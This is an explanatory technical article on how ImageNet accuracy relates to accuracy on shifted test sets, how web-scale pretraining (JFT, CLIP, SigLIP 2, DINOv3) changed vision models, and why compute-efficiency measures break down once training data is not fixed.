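CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, does better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicts. Its largest version scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, according to figures collected in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023). The line predicts 64.1%, so CLIP's effective robustness is 6.0 points. A model on the line would need 81.2% on ImageNet to match CLIP's ImageNetV2 score.

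### How widely the line holds

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, two sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles. Among ordinary models, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00), and almost as much on ObjectNet and one video set (0.95 each). The fit was weaker on the other video set (0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Changing the architecture moved models along the line but rarely off it.

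Techniques designed for robustness mostly did not help. Many work well against artificial changes such as added noise or blur, but a model's effective robustness to these changes correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a network.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar linear relationships outside ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. They used the probit, which is similar to the logit but based on the normal distribution.

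| Training data | Shifted test data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a re-collected test set) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | The same task, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects with other lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, ImageNet weights | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
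| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty *τ* and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, the classifier's average accuracy is

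*Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )*

The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill. A second test set has a different *μ* and *σ*, but each classifier keeps its *s*. Plotting the classifiers' probits on one test set against those on the other therefore gives a straight line, and the ranking stays the same. The model's obvious weakness is that it gives each classifier a single skill for all kinds of images. Two classifiers that use different clues in the image could rank differently on different test sets.

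### Where the line breaks

ImageNet-A is deliberately difficult because it includes only web images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. No ImageNet-A score corresponds to AlexNet's level of accuracy, so the 44-fold reduction in training compute needed to reach that level can't be measured on this dataset.

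The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted images can disappear entirely in medical imaging. In Camelyon17, models classify whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains cancer, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and has its own staining and scanning. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relation tighter.

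Artificial noise also weakened the correlation between accuracy on the original and altered images. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images.

More accurate models can do worse on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the training lengths that gave higher accuracy on hospitals in the training data tended to give lower accuracy on the new hospital. The pattern disappears when only the ten-epoch versions of all ten networks are plotted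 together, because differences between the networks hide it. They suggest that earlier studies missed inverse patterns for this reason.

They also saw inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where a network that relies on the background to identify the kind of bird does well when birds appear in their usual surroundings and fails when they don't. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features is enough to make the correlation negative.

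These cases limit how far the ImageNet result generalises, but they don't overturn it. Waterbirds was built with a strong false clue, and Camelyon17 images have a hospital-specific look that a network can learn instead of the disease. Ordinary ImageNet models have shown no comparable reversal on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The reversals occur mostly on specialised tasks, where ImageNet accuracy was already a poor guide to accuracy after fine-tuning.

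### What the line implies for training compute

Models on the line keep their ImageNet order, so they meet the condition for an equal saving.

The six networks that set the efficiency records are close to the line. Taori and colleagues list effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for four of them.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | −0.3 |
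| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | +1.0 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 69.4 | −0.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 76.5 | −0.8 |

EfficientNet-b0 is half a point further below the line than AlexNet. If that gap also held at AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-b0 would need about half a point more on ImageNet to match AlexNet on ImageNetV2. The extra training would probably be short, because EfficientNet-b0 passes AlexNet's accuracy after four epochs, when its own accuracy is still rising quickly. A full extra epoch would still leave a 35-fold efficiency gain, down from 44-fold.

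Those figures describe fully trained networks, while the 44-fold figure depends on a network whose training stopped very early. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Miller and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch and found that the partly trained networks lay on the same line as the finished ones (R² of 0.99). They found the same on the satellite images and the rendered objects. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues saw the relation change with the number of epochs, but the finished models did not follow a line there either. It is therefore reasonable to expect the 44-fold saving to hold on ImageNetV2, and probably on ObjectNet, though nobody appears to have measured it directly.

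A user who wants a higher score on new test images needs the efficiency gain measured at a higher ImageNet accuracy. On the fitted line, 72% on ImageNetV2 corresponds to about 83% on ImageNet, which no network reached in 2012.

### Accuracy above the line

Most models clearly above the line were trained on data outside the standard ImageNet training set. Among the more accurate models in the study by Taori and colleagues, the largest gains on ImageNetV2 came from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (2.1 points) and from networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images (about 1.5 points). An EfficientNet that also learned from 300 million Google images gained 1.1 points, which cut its drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. However, a ResNet-101 pretrained on the same Google collection was 0.2 points below the line. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the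 images, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone does not explain the gains.

CLIP's gains were much larger, and it differs from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of these gains: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions, using text to name the classes at test time, and the training objective.

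To isolate the effect of language, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* recovered the Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. It then compared models trained on the pictures with these captions, as CLIP is, with models trained on the same pictures with class labels. The caption-trained models were roughly as accurate on shifted data as ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so captions alone gave no extra robustness.

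They also ran the reverse experiment on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from the public YFCC dataset. They pretrained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. Its accuracy came close to that of CLIP-style training without using any language model. They conclude that the more diverse mix of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

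Part of CLIP's lead also comes from the choice of standard test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. A model looks robust when the standard test comes from a different source than its training data, because its standard score is then low for its ability.

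Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

*logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b*

A parallel experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks appeared to have 3.9 points of effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 when CIFAR-10 was the only standard test. This fell to 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second standard test. CLIP-like models' gains shrank in the same way.

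Shi and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that CLIP is unusually robust, but they add evidence that ImageNet accuracy is an incomplete measure of models trained on other data. CLIP does better on ImageNetV2 than one would predict from its 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, whether or not the difference is called robustness. The ImageNet efficiency measure can't reflect this gain because its rules exclude outside images.

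The efficiency measure can also miss gains from training on ImageNet data alone. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with two unusual kinds of augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix. It scored 10.2 points above the trend line for standard models on ImageNet-R, but its ImageNet accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The efficiency measure would therefore rate this recipe as slightly worse. DeepAugment gave no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so the benefit was specific to renditions.

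### Household objects around the world

ImageNet's pictures come disproportionately from Western countries. Richards and colleagues tested 98 models, from early ResNets to CLIP and DINOv2, on photographs that households around the world had taken and labelled. The photographs came from DollarStreet, which has 38,000 from 54 countries, and GeoDE, which has 61,000 from six world regions.

For each point gained on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.53 points on DollarStreet, 1.18 on ImageNetV2, and an average of 1.44 on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. A ten-point gain on DollarStreet therefore corresponded to a gain of about 19 points on ImageNet.

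Accuracy on DollarStreet still rose with ImageNet accuracy, closely following a line (R² of 0.93), so a compute saving at matching thresholds should largely carry over. But reaching a given score on such photographs requires a model with much higher ImageNet accuracy, and therefore more compute.

Averages also hide large regional differences. On DollarStreet, as ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy for European homes improved almost twice as fast as for African homes. The gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Much of this increase was among the weaker models, since ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points and the best CLIP model had 17.0. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates and the gaps were smaller, at 5.0 and 6.5 points, so the growing disparity may be partly specific to DollarStreet.

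In early experiments, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures cut the gap by more than two-thirds on both datasets. This takes little compute, but it depends on the pictures the developer has, and the ImageNet measure holds those fixed.

### Web-trained models and leaked test images

Recent models are still less accurate on renditions than on photographs. Volkov and colleagues tagged 410 validation images that show a toy, drawing or other imitation of an object, and compared models' accuracy on them with that on all single-label images. EfficientNetV2, trained with class labels, was 9.8 points less accurate on the renditions, and DINOv3 was 7.3 points less accurate. The gap was about four points for the image-and-caption models SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and between 1.3 and 2.3 points for the three general-purpose models.

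Volkov and colleagues credit language supervision for the smaller loss, but the models also differ in training images, which were the main cause in the controlled experiments on CLIP. With 410 images, the margin of error on each score is about four points, so only the larger differences are reliable. GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than EVA-02, which lost 4.2 points, but it classified 75.6% of the renditions correctly, compared with 87.3% for EVA-02.

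Labelling errors in the shifted test sets add further uncertainty. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree and counted how often the shared answer differed from the label. The rate was 4.7% with the corrected ImageNet labels and 11.2% with ImageNetV2's. They attribute the excess to mislabelled pictures and estimate that ImageNetV2 has at least 436 among its 10,000. For a set of black-and-white sketches, they estimate at least 2,861 of 50,889. These estimates assume that the two models are as reliable on the shifted images as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for sketches. Because the comparison uses corrected ImageNet labels, it also does not show that ImageNetV2's labels are worse than ImageNet's original ones.

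Test images may also have been in the training data. ImageNetV2's pictures had been on Flickr for years before CLIP's developers collected images from the web, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) examines this problem in models that answer questions about images. Its method changes test material and checks whether a model still performs well. It consistently identified models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose, while earlier methods failed or gave inconsistent results. The experiment did not cover ImageNet's shifted test sets.

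Even without exact copies, web data can contain the same kinds of pictures as a shifted test. Taori and colleagues raised this concern about the Instagram models' high scores on ImageNet-R, since nobody outside the company knew how many drawings and toys the Instagram images included. For these models, ImageNet-R may not be a shift. The YFCC results are easier to interpret because the training images are public. Those models also rose above the ImageNet line on ImageNetV2, so leaks of test images into private datasets are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, YFCC and ImageNetV2 both come from Flickr and could share pictures.

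## The move to pretraining on large web datasets

The networks behind the 44-fold figure learned only from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Between 2017 and 2021, the developers of the most accurate vision models switched to pretraining on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and used ImageNet only for a last stage of training or as a test. Web images don't come with carefully checked labels, so the developers used automatically generated labels, the text beside each image, or the images alone as the training signal.

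### Noisy labels

JFT-300M is an internal Google collection of 300 million images with 375 million labels from 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals, links between pages and user feedback. About 20% of the labels are wrong, and some confuse tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this much data would help despite the labeling errors.

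A JFT image can have several labels, so researchers trained a ResNet-101 to predict separately whether each label applies. If the network assigns probability *p* to a label, the loss for that label is −log *p* when the image has it and −log(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. Training reduces the sum of these losses over all labels. Developers can then fine-tune the resulting backbone for their own tasks.

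Four passes through JFT took about two months on 50 GPUs. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network scored 79.2%, against 77.5% for the same design trained from scratch. As a detector backbone, it raised AP on COCO from 34.3 to 36.7, or to 37.4 when the JFT training started from ImageNet weights. Segmentation and human pose estimation improved too. The ImageNet efficiency measure excludes outside data, so it doesn't capture any of these gains.

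Sun and colleagues also pretrained ResNet-101 on ImageNet for different lengths of time and used each version as the backbone of a COCO detector. The detector scored 25.9 AP with 6 epochs of pretraining, 27.4 with 12 and 34.5 with 150. EfficientNet-b0 needed only four epochs to match AlexNet, so a network trained only to that point is probably a much worse starting point for a detector than a fully trained one. The COCO results may exaggerate the difference, because Sun and colleagues' ImageNet recipe does not lower the learning rate until after 30 epochs, and a schedule designed for a short run would have done better.

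Other groups soon used more data. In 2018 Mahajan and colleagues trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, with the users' hashtags as labels, and gained more than five points after fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reports that the training took 19 GPU-years, equivalent to one processor running for 19 years. Google's Big Transfer project pretrained larger ResNets on JFT, and Google followed it with the Vision Transformer in 2020.

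*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that JFT made the switch to transformers easier, and that matching the original Vision Transformer without JFT took substantial effort. All the current encoders discussed below are vision transformers, so a test restricted to ImageNet data would have undervalued the design in 2020. Google later trained much larger versions on 3 to 4 billion JFT images. The largest, ViT-22B, has 22 billion parameters and reaches 89.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe.

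### Images and their captions

A fixed list of labels limits what a model can learn to name, so Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with ordinary text instead. They searched the web for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, which gave them 400 million pairs.

The initial approach to CLIP was to predict each image's caption word by word, but the model learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, in any order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Switching to a contrastive objective, which only requires matching images to their captions, made learning another four times as fast. The combined 12-fold gain in training efficiency is about the same as MobileNet's gain over AlexNet in the 44-fold series, but it too falls outside the ImageNet measure.

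The contrastive objective works on a batch of *N* pairs. An image encoder turns picture *i* into a vector *uᵢ*, and a text encoder turns caption *j* into a vector *vⱼ*, both scaled to length 1. The similarity score of picture *i* and caption *j* is

*sᵢⱼ = eᵗ × (uᵢ · vⱼ)*

where *t* is a number the model learns during training. The loss is

*L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]*

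The first logarithm is of the probability that the model picks the right caption for picture *i* out of all *N* captions. The second is of the probability that it picks the right picture for caption *i*. The loss falls as matching vectors move closer together and mismatched ones move apart.

CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Suppose a picture's similarity is 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to every other. If *eᵗ*, the factor that multiplies these similarities, were 1, the right caption would get a probability of only 0.004%. At 100, the highest value Radford and colleagues allowed, its probability is over 99.99%. A large *eᵗ* therefore turns small differences in angle into near-certain probabilities.

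CLIP's trained image and text encoders share one vector space, so it can classify pictures without learning from any labelled examples. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the model chooses the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. An earlier system had reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet this way, and CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's training pictures.

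Google's ALIGN applied the same approach to a billion-scale dataset. Neither company released its training data, so the LAION project assembled open datasets of web images and captions. OpenCLIP, the first open replication of CLIP, trained on LAION data.

SigLIP 2, a family of Google models, learns from 10 billion images with 12 billion texts in 109 languages. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe a loss that treats each of the *N* × *N* combinations of picture and caption as its own yes-or-no question:

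*L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ × (sᵢⱼ + b) )*

Here *zᵢⱼ* is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, *b* is a learned offset, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. The model is also trained to write captions and to predict the box around an object that a phrase describes. For the last fifth of training, it also predicts the features of hidden patches. Google added these tasks because CLIP-style models are weak at locating objects.

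### Images alone

Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels or text. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, selected a varied subset of 1.69 billion, and added images similar to those in established vision datasets, plus some of the datasets themselves.

Two copies of the network look at each picture. The student sees several crops, some small and some large, and learns to give the same output as the teacher, which sees the large crops. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The training objective is

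*L = L(DINO) + L(iBOT) + 0.1 × L(Koleo)*

The DINO term compares outputs for the whole image, the iBOT term makes the student predict the teacher's features for hidden patches, and the Koleo term spreads the features of different images apart. Training produces only an image encoder. To get labels, boxes or masks, a developer trains a small extra part on the encoder's features.

The DINOv3 run also showed a weakness in using ImageNet accuracy to measure progress, since it can rise while a model gets worse at segmentation. The largest network, with 6.7 billion parameters, kept improving on ImageNet throughout training. Its segmentation score on PASCAL VOC peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early values, because the features of individual patches had become less specific to their location.

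Siméoni and colleagues repaired the damage with an extra loss that they call Gram anchoring:

*L(Gram) = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²*

Each row of *X_S* is the student's feature vector for one patch, so *X_S X_Sᵀ* gives the similarity between every pair of patches. *X_G* holds the same features from an earlier snapshot of the model, before they degraded. The loss keeps these similarities close to the snapshot's but lets the features themselves change. Segmentation results improved within 10,000 steps, while the effect on whole-image benchmarks was mild.

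This training still used ImageNet's images, but without their labels. One batch in ten consisted only of ImageNet images, which amounts to about 320 passes through the training set in one million steps of 4,096 images each.

### Three kinds of ImageNet score

Developers obtain these models' ImageNet scores in different ways. Fine-tuning uses ImageNet's labels to adjust the whole network, while linear probing uses them to train only a classifier on the network's frozen features. Zero-shot classification uses the class names but no ImageNet labels, so the score also depends on how well those names match the language of web captions.

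The largest SigLIP 2 model has a zero-shot accuracy of 85.0%, while Siméoni and colleagues measured 89.1% with a linear probe at a somewhat higher image resolution. The four-point difference between these evaluations is larger than the gap between most leading models, so a ranking that mixes zero-shot and fine-tuned scores means little.

| Model | Year | Pretraining data | Published training effort | ImageNet top-1 | Kind of score |
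|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 on JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million images, noisy labels | About 8 GPU-years; 1.2 billion images processed | 79.2 | Fine-tuned |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 400 million image-text pairs | 12.8 billion pairs processed | 75.5 | Zero-shot |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-L/16 | 2025 | 10 billion images, 12 billion texts | 40 billion pairs processed | 82.5 | Zero-shot |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-g/16 | 2025 | Same | 40 billion pairs processed, on up to 2,048 of Google's TPU chips | 85.0 | Zero-shot |
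| SigLIP 2, ViT-g/16 | 2025 | Same | Same run | 89.1 | Linear probe |
| Perception Encoder, ViT-G/14 | 2025 | Image-text pairs | 86 billion pairs processed | 89.3 | Linear probe |
| DINOv3, ViT-7B | 2025 | 1.69 billion images and smaller added sets, no labels | 4.1 billion images processed on 256 GPUs, before Gram anchoring | 88.4 | Linear probe |

The 2017 and 2021 scores are out of date. CLIP's ViT-L/14 and SigLIP 2's ViT-L/16 are about the same size and divide an image into the same number of patches, but SigLIP 2's model scores seven points higher.

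The effort column counts images processed, which is only a rough substitute for FLOPs because the networks differ greatly in size. The difference in scale is still clear. EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet's accuracy after processing 5.1 million images, and CLIP processed 2,500 times as many. Counting all the crops its student network sees, DINOv3 processed about 950 trillion pixels, roughly 150 times as many as a 100-epoch ImageNet run.

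### ImageNet as one column among many

Current papers on vision encoders still report ImageNet accuracy, but alongside many other results. Siméoni and colleagues also tested encoders on detection, segmentation, depth estimation, 3D matching, object tracking in video, action recognition, and finding other pictures of the same landmark or artwork. The table gives some of their results for four models, all with frozen encoders.

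| Model | ImageNet, linear probe | Species (iNaturalist 2021) | Tracking in video (DAVIS) | Artwork retrieval (Met) | Actions in video (Kinetics-400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 87.0 | 49.8 | 10.6 | 87.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 62.9 | 13.9 | 86.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 55.4 | 87.8 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 76.6 | 44.6 | 84.4 |

The models' ImageNet scores are within two points of each other, but their tracking scores differ by more than 33 points and their retrieval scores by about 45. The two models with the highest ImageNet scores did worst on both tasks. For actions in video, the ranking roughly matches the ImageNet ranking. DINOv3's developers chose these tests, and tracking relies on the local features they set out to improve. A neutral selection would probably favour DINOv3 less, but it would not remove gaps this large between models with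 nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

Many developers now choose an encoder for a multimodal assistant, a language model that also accepts images. The encoder turns an image into features, and a small network called the projector converts them into a form the language model can process. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such assistants from 70 encoders and three language models. They froze each encoder, trained the rest of the assistant with the same recipe, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks, which included answering questions about images, reading text and writing captions.

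The encoders' linear-probe scores predicted their ranking in the assistants only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.59 depending on the language model. RAVEL, which Yang and colleagues designed, reached 0.82 to 0.90. It measures whether pictures that the encoder treats as similar have captions that the language model also treats as similar. An encoder's usefulness in an assistant therefore depends partly on the language model it works with, which a test of the encoder alone can't capture. The three language models were small, with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the correlations might differ for larger ones.

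### Vision encoders in 2026

No one encoder leads on every task. *TIPSv2* (2026) compares a new image-text encoder with DINOv3 at the same model size (ViT-L) on six evaluations. Only one uses ImageNet, for zero-shot classification, and the others include segmentation, depth and caption retrieval. The new encoder, trained on less data, won four of the six.

Instead of training a new encoder from the web alone, some developers combine existing ones through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the features of one or more teachers. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes a small encoder, intended for phones and similar devices, that learns from several specialised models. Its developers found that distilling the specialists into one large intermediate model, and then distilling that model into the small one, worked better than skipping the intermediate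 step. According to *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026), the distilled encoder C-RADIOv4 can replace the vision encoder inside SAM 3, Meta's segmentation system, and one version runs faster than the original. Counting only the student's training would greatly understate the compute behind such models, because the teachers did most of the learning from raw images.

Image generators now also compete with specialised vision systems. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, continued training Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro on its original data with a small share of vision tasks mixed in. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives its answers as images. For example, when asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it produces an image from which a program can extract the yellow pixels as the mask.

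On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the image generator Vision Banana scored 69.9 mIoU and SAM 3 scored 65.2, although neither had trained on it. A specialised network that had trained on it scored 84.2. On metric depth, Vision Banana slightly beat the dedicated depth model Depth Anything 3 (0.929 against 0.918, where 1 is best). These results suggest that learning to generate images gives a network much of the ability needed for segmentation and depth estimation, which an ImageNet accuracy target doesn't measure.

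### General-purpose models on standard vision tasks

Chatbots that accept pictures can attempt many vision tasks directly. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested seven of them on ImageNet, COCO and other standard datasets. The models mostly answer in text, so the researchers broke each task into simpler questions. To find an object, they divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid, asked the model which cells contained part of the object, discarded the other cells and repeated the process on the remaining area.

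GPT-4o did best on four of the six tasks but trailed the specialised systems on all six. It scored 77.2% on ImageNet, against 90.9% for the best specialised classifier in the comparison, and 31.9 AP on a simplified version of COCO, against 80.2 for the detector Co-DETR. Part of the detection gap came from the grid method, since Co-DETR scored only 51.5 when its boxes went through the same procedure. The models did better at naming things than at judging depth or the direction a surface faces.

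These scores are also out of date. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with a dedicated model for each task.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection (F1 score) | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation from a text request | 81.3 | 77.0 |
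| 3D object detection | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Human pose estimation | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Video segmentation | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Identifying cells in microscope slides | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |

General-purpose models now match or beat dedicated ones at finding and outlining objects in ordinary pictures. The detection score accepts a box at an IoU of 0.5, the most lenient of COCO's ten thresholds, so it is a weak measure of exact placement. The six models' detection scores ranged from 31.1 to 89.1. General-purpose models still trail dedicated ones by a wide margin on tasks that need precise geometry or specialised knowledge, and all six did far worse than the dedicated system on microscope slides.

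ImageNet isn't among the 55 benchmarks. Rasheed and colleagues chose tests on which the strongest models still had room to improve.

Scoring a chatbot on ImageNet is also difficult because the result depends on the test procedure. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on validation pictures from 625 of the classes. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when it had to choose from the full list of 1,000 names and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. It scored 62.0% when it described the picture freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest class name. GPT-4o did better with the list (75.4% against 70.9%), so no single procedure is fair to every model.

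Corrected labels helped general-purpose models most, as in the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. GPT-4o's best score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 stayed at about 90%, which nearly halved the gap between them. Changing the evaluation procedure alone can therefore shift a chatbot's ImageNet score by more than ten points, and correcting the labels can shift it by several more.

### Closed datasets

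JFT, CLIP's image-text pairs, WebLI (the dataset behind SigLIP 2) and DINOv3's Instagram pictures all remain private. The weights of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are public, so anyone can test the finished models, but outsiders can't measure how efficiently a given method learns from the private data. The ImageNet measure worked because any researcher could train a new network on the same 1.28 million pictures and count the operations. Only Google can compare methods this way on JFT.

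Public substitutes solve part of the problem. In the comparison of encoders by Tschannen and colleagues, OpenCLIP's zero-shot ImageNet score was 1.9 points above CLIP's for ViT-B/16 and 1.5 points below it for the larger ViT-L/14. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) provides a cleaner test of private data. In its method, a trained classifier labels the extra images. An EfficientNet-B7 reached 86.4% with unlabelled JFT images as the extra data and 86.2% with the public Flickr collection YFCC100M. JFT's images were hardly better than public ones for this method, though the experiment didn't test the value of JFT's labels.

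Only the owners of a private dataset can check it for leaked test images. Sun and colleagues searched the private dataset JFT-300M for near-duplicates of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found them for 5,536, or 11%. Removing those images from the test changed the fine-tuned network's score only from 79.2% to 79.3%, so the overlap had little effect in that case. Later models are far larger and may memorize more of their training data.

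General-purpose chatbots pose the same problem, since their developers rarely disclose the training data. Ramachandran and colleagues worked around it by testing the models on photographs that first appeared online after the models' release. The models handled the new pictures well, and the researchers found no evidence that contamination had distorted their results. This approach can test whether contamination has inflated a model's accuracy, but not how much data or compute the model needed to reach that accuracy.

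Sometimes outsiders can't even test a model's accuracy themselves. When Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with Google's JFT-trained transformers, they took the transformers' scores from a Google paper and warned that the paper's test procedure was slightly different, so the scores are not directly comparable.

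## Measuring efficiency when the training data is not fixed

The 44-fold figure measures algorithms alone because every network was trained on the same images. This method no longer isolates algorithms once developers choose their own data. A developer with more images usually trains for longer, so data and compute grow together. The quality of the images and their labels also matters, and it has no standard unit.

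*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models trained on different sets of captioned web images. The table gives each model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and its training compute relative to one training run of the mid-sized ViT-L/14 network.

| Training data | Distinct pairs (billions) | Pairs processed (billions) | Network | Relative compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
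| OpenAI's private set | 0.4 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 75.5 |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 72.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 73.1 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | 34 | ViT-H/14 | 5.9 | 78.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | 34 | ViT-g/14 | 9.0 | 78.5 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 | 13 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 79.2 |

The four ViT-L/14 models used the same compute, but their accuracies span more than six points. OpenAI's dataset and LAION-400M are also the same size, so the 2.7-point gap between the models trained on them comes mostly from which pairs the datasets contain. Reaching 78% took 5.9 units of compute on LAION-2B and at most one on DataComp-1B. The compute needed to reach 78% therefore depends on the training data.

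### Architectures that change places

The choice of data can also reverse the ranking of two network designs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer and pretrained it on three datasets of increasing size. On ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size, and the large version did worse than the base version. With the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, the large and base versions performed about equally. The larger networks showed their full advantage only with JFT-300M.

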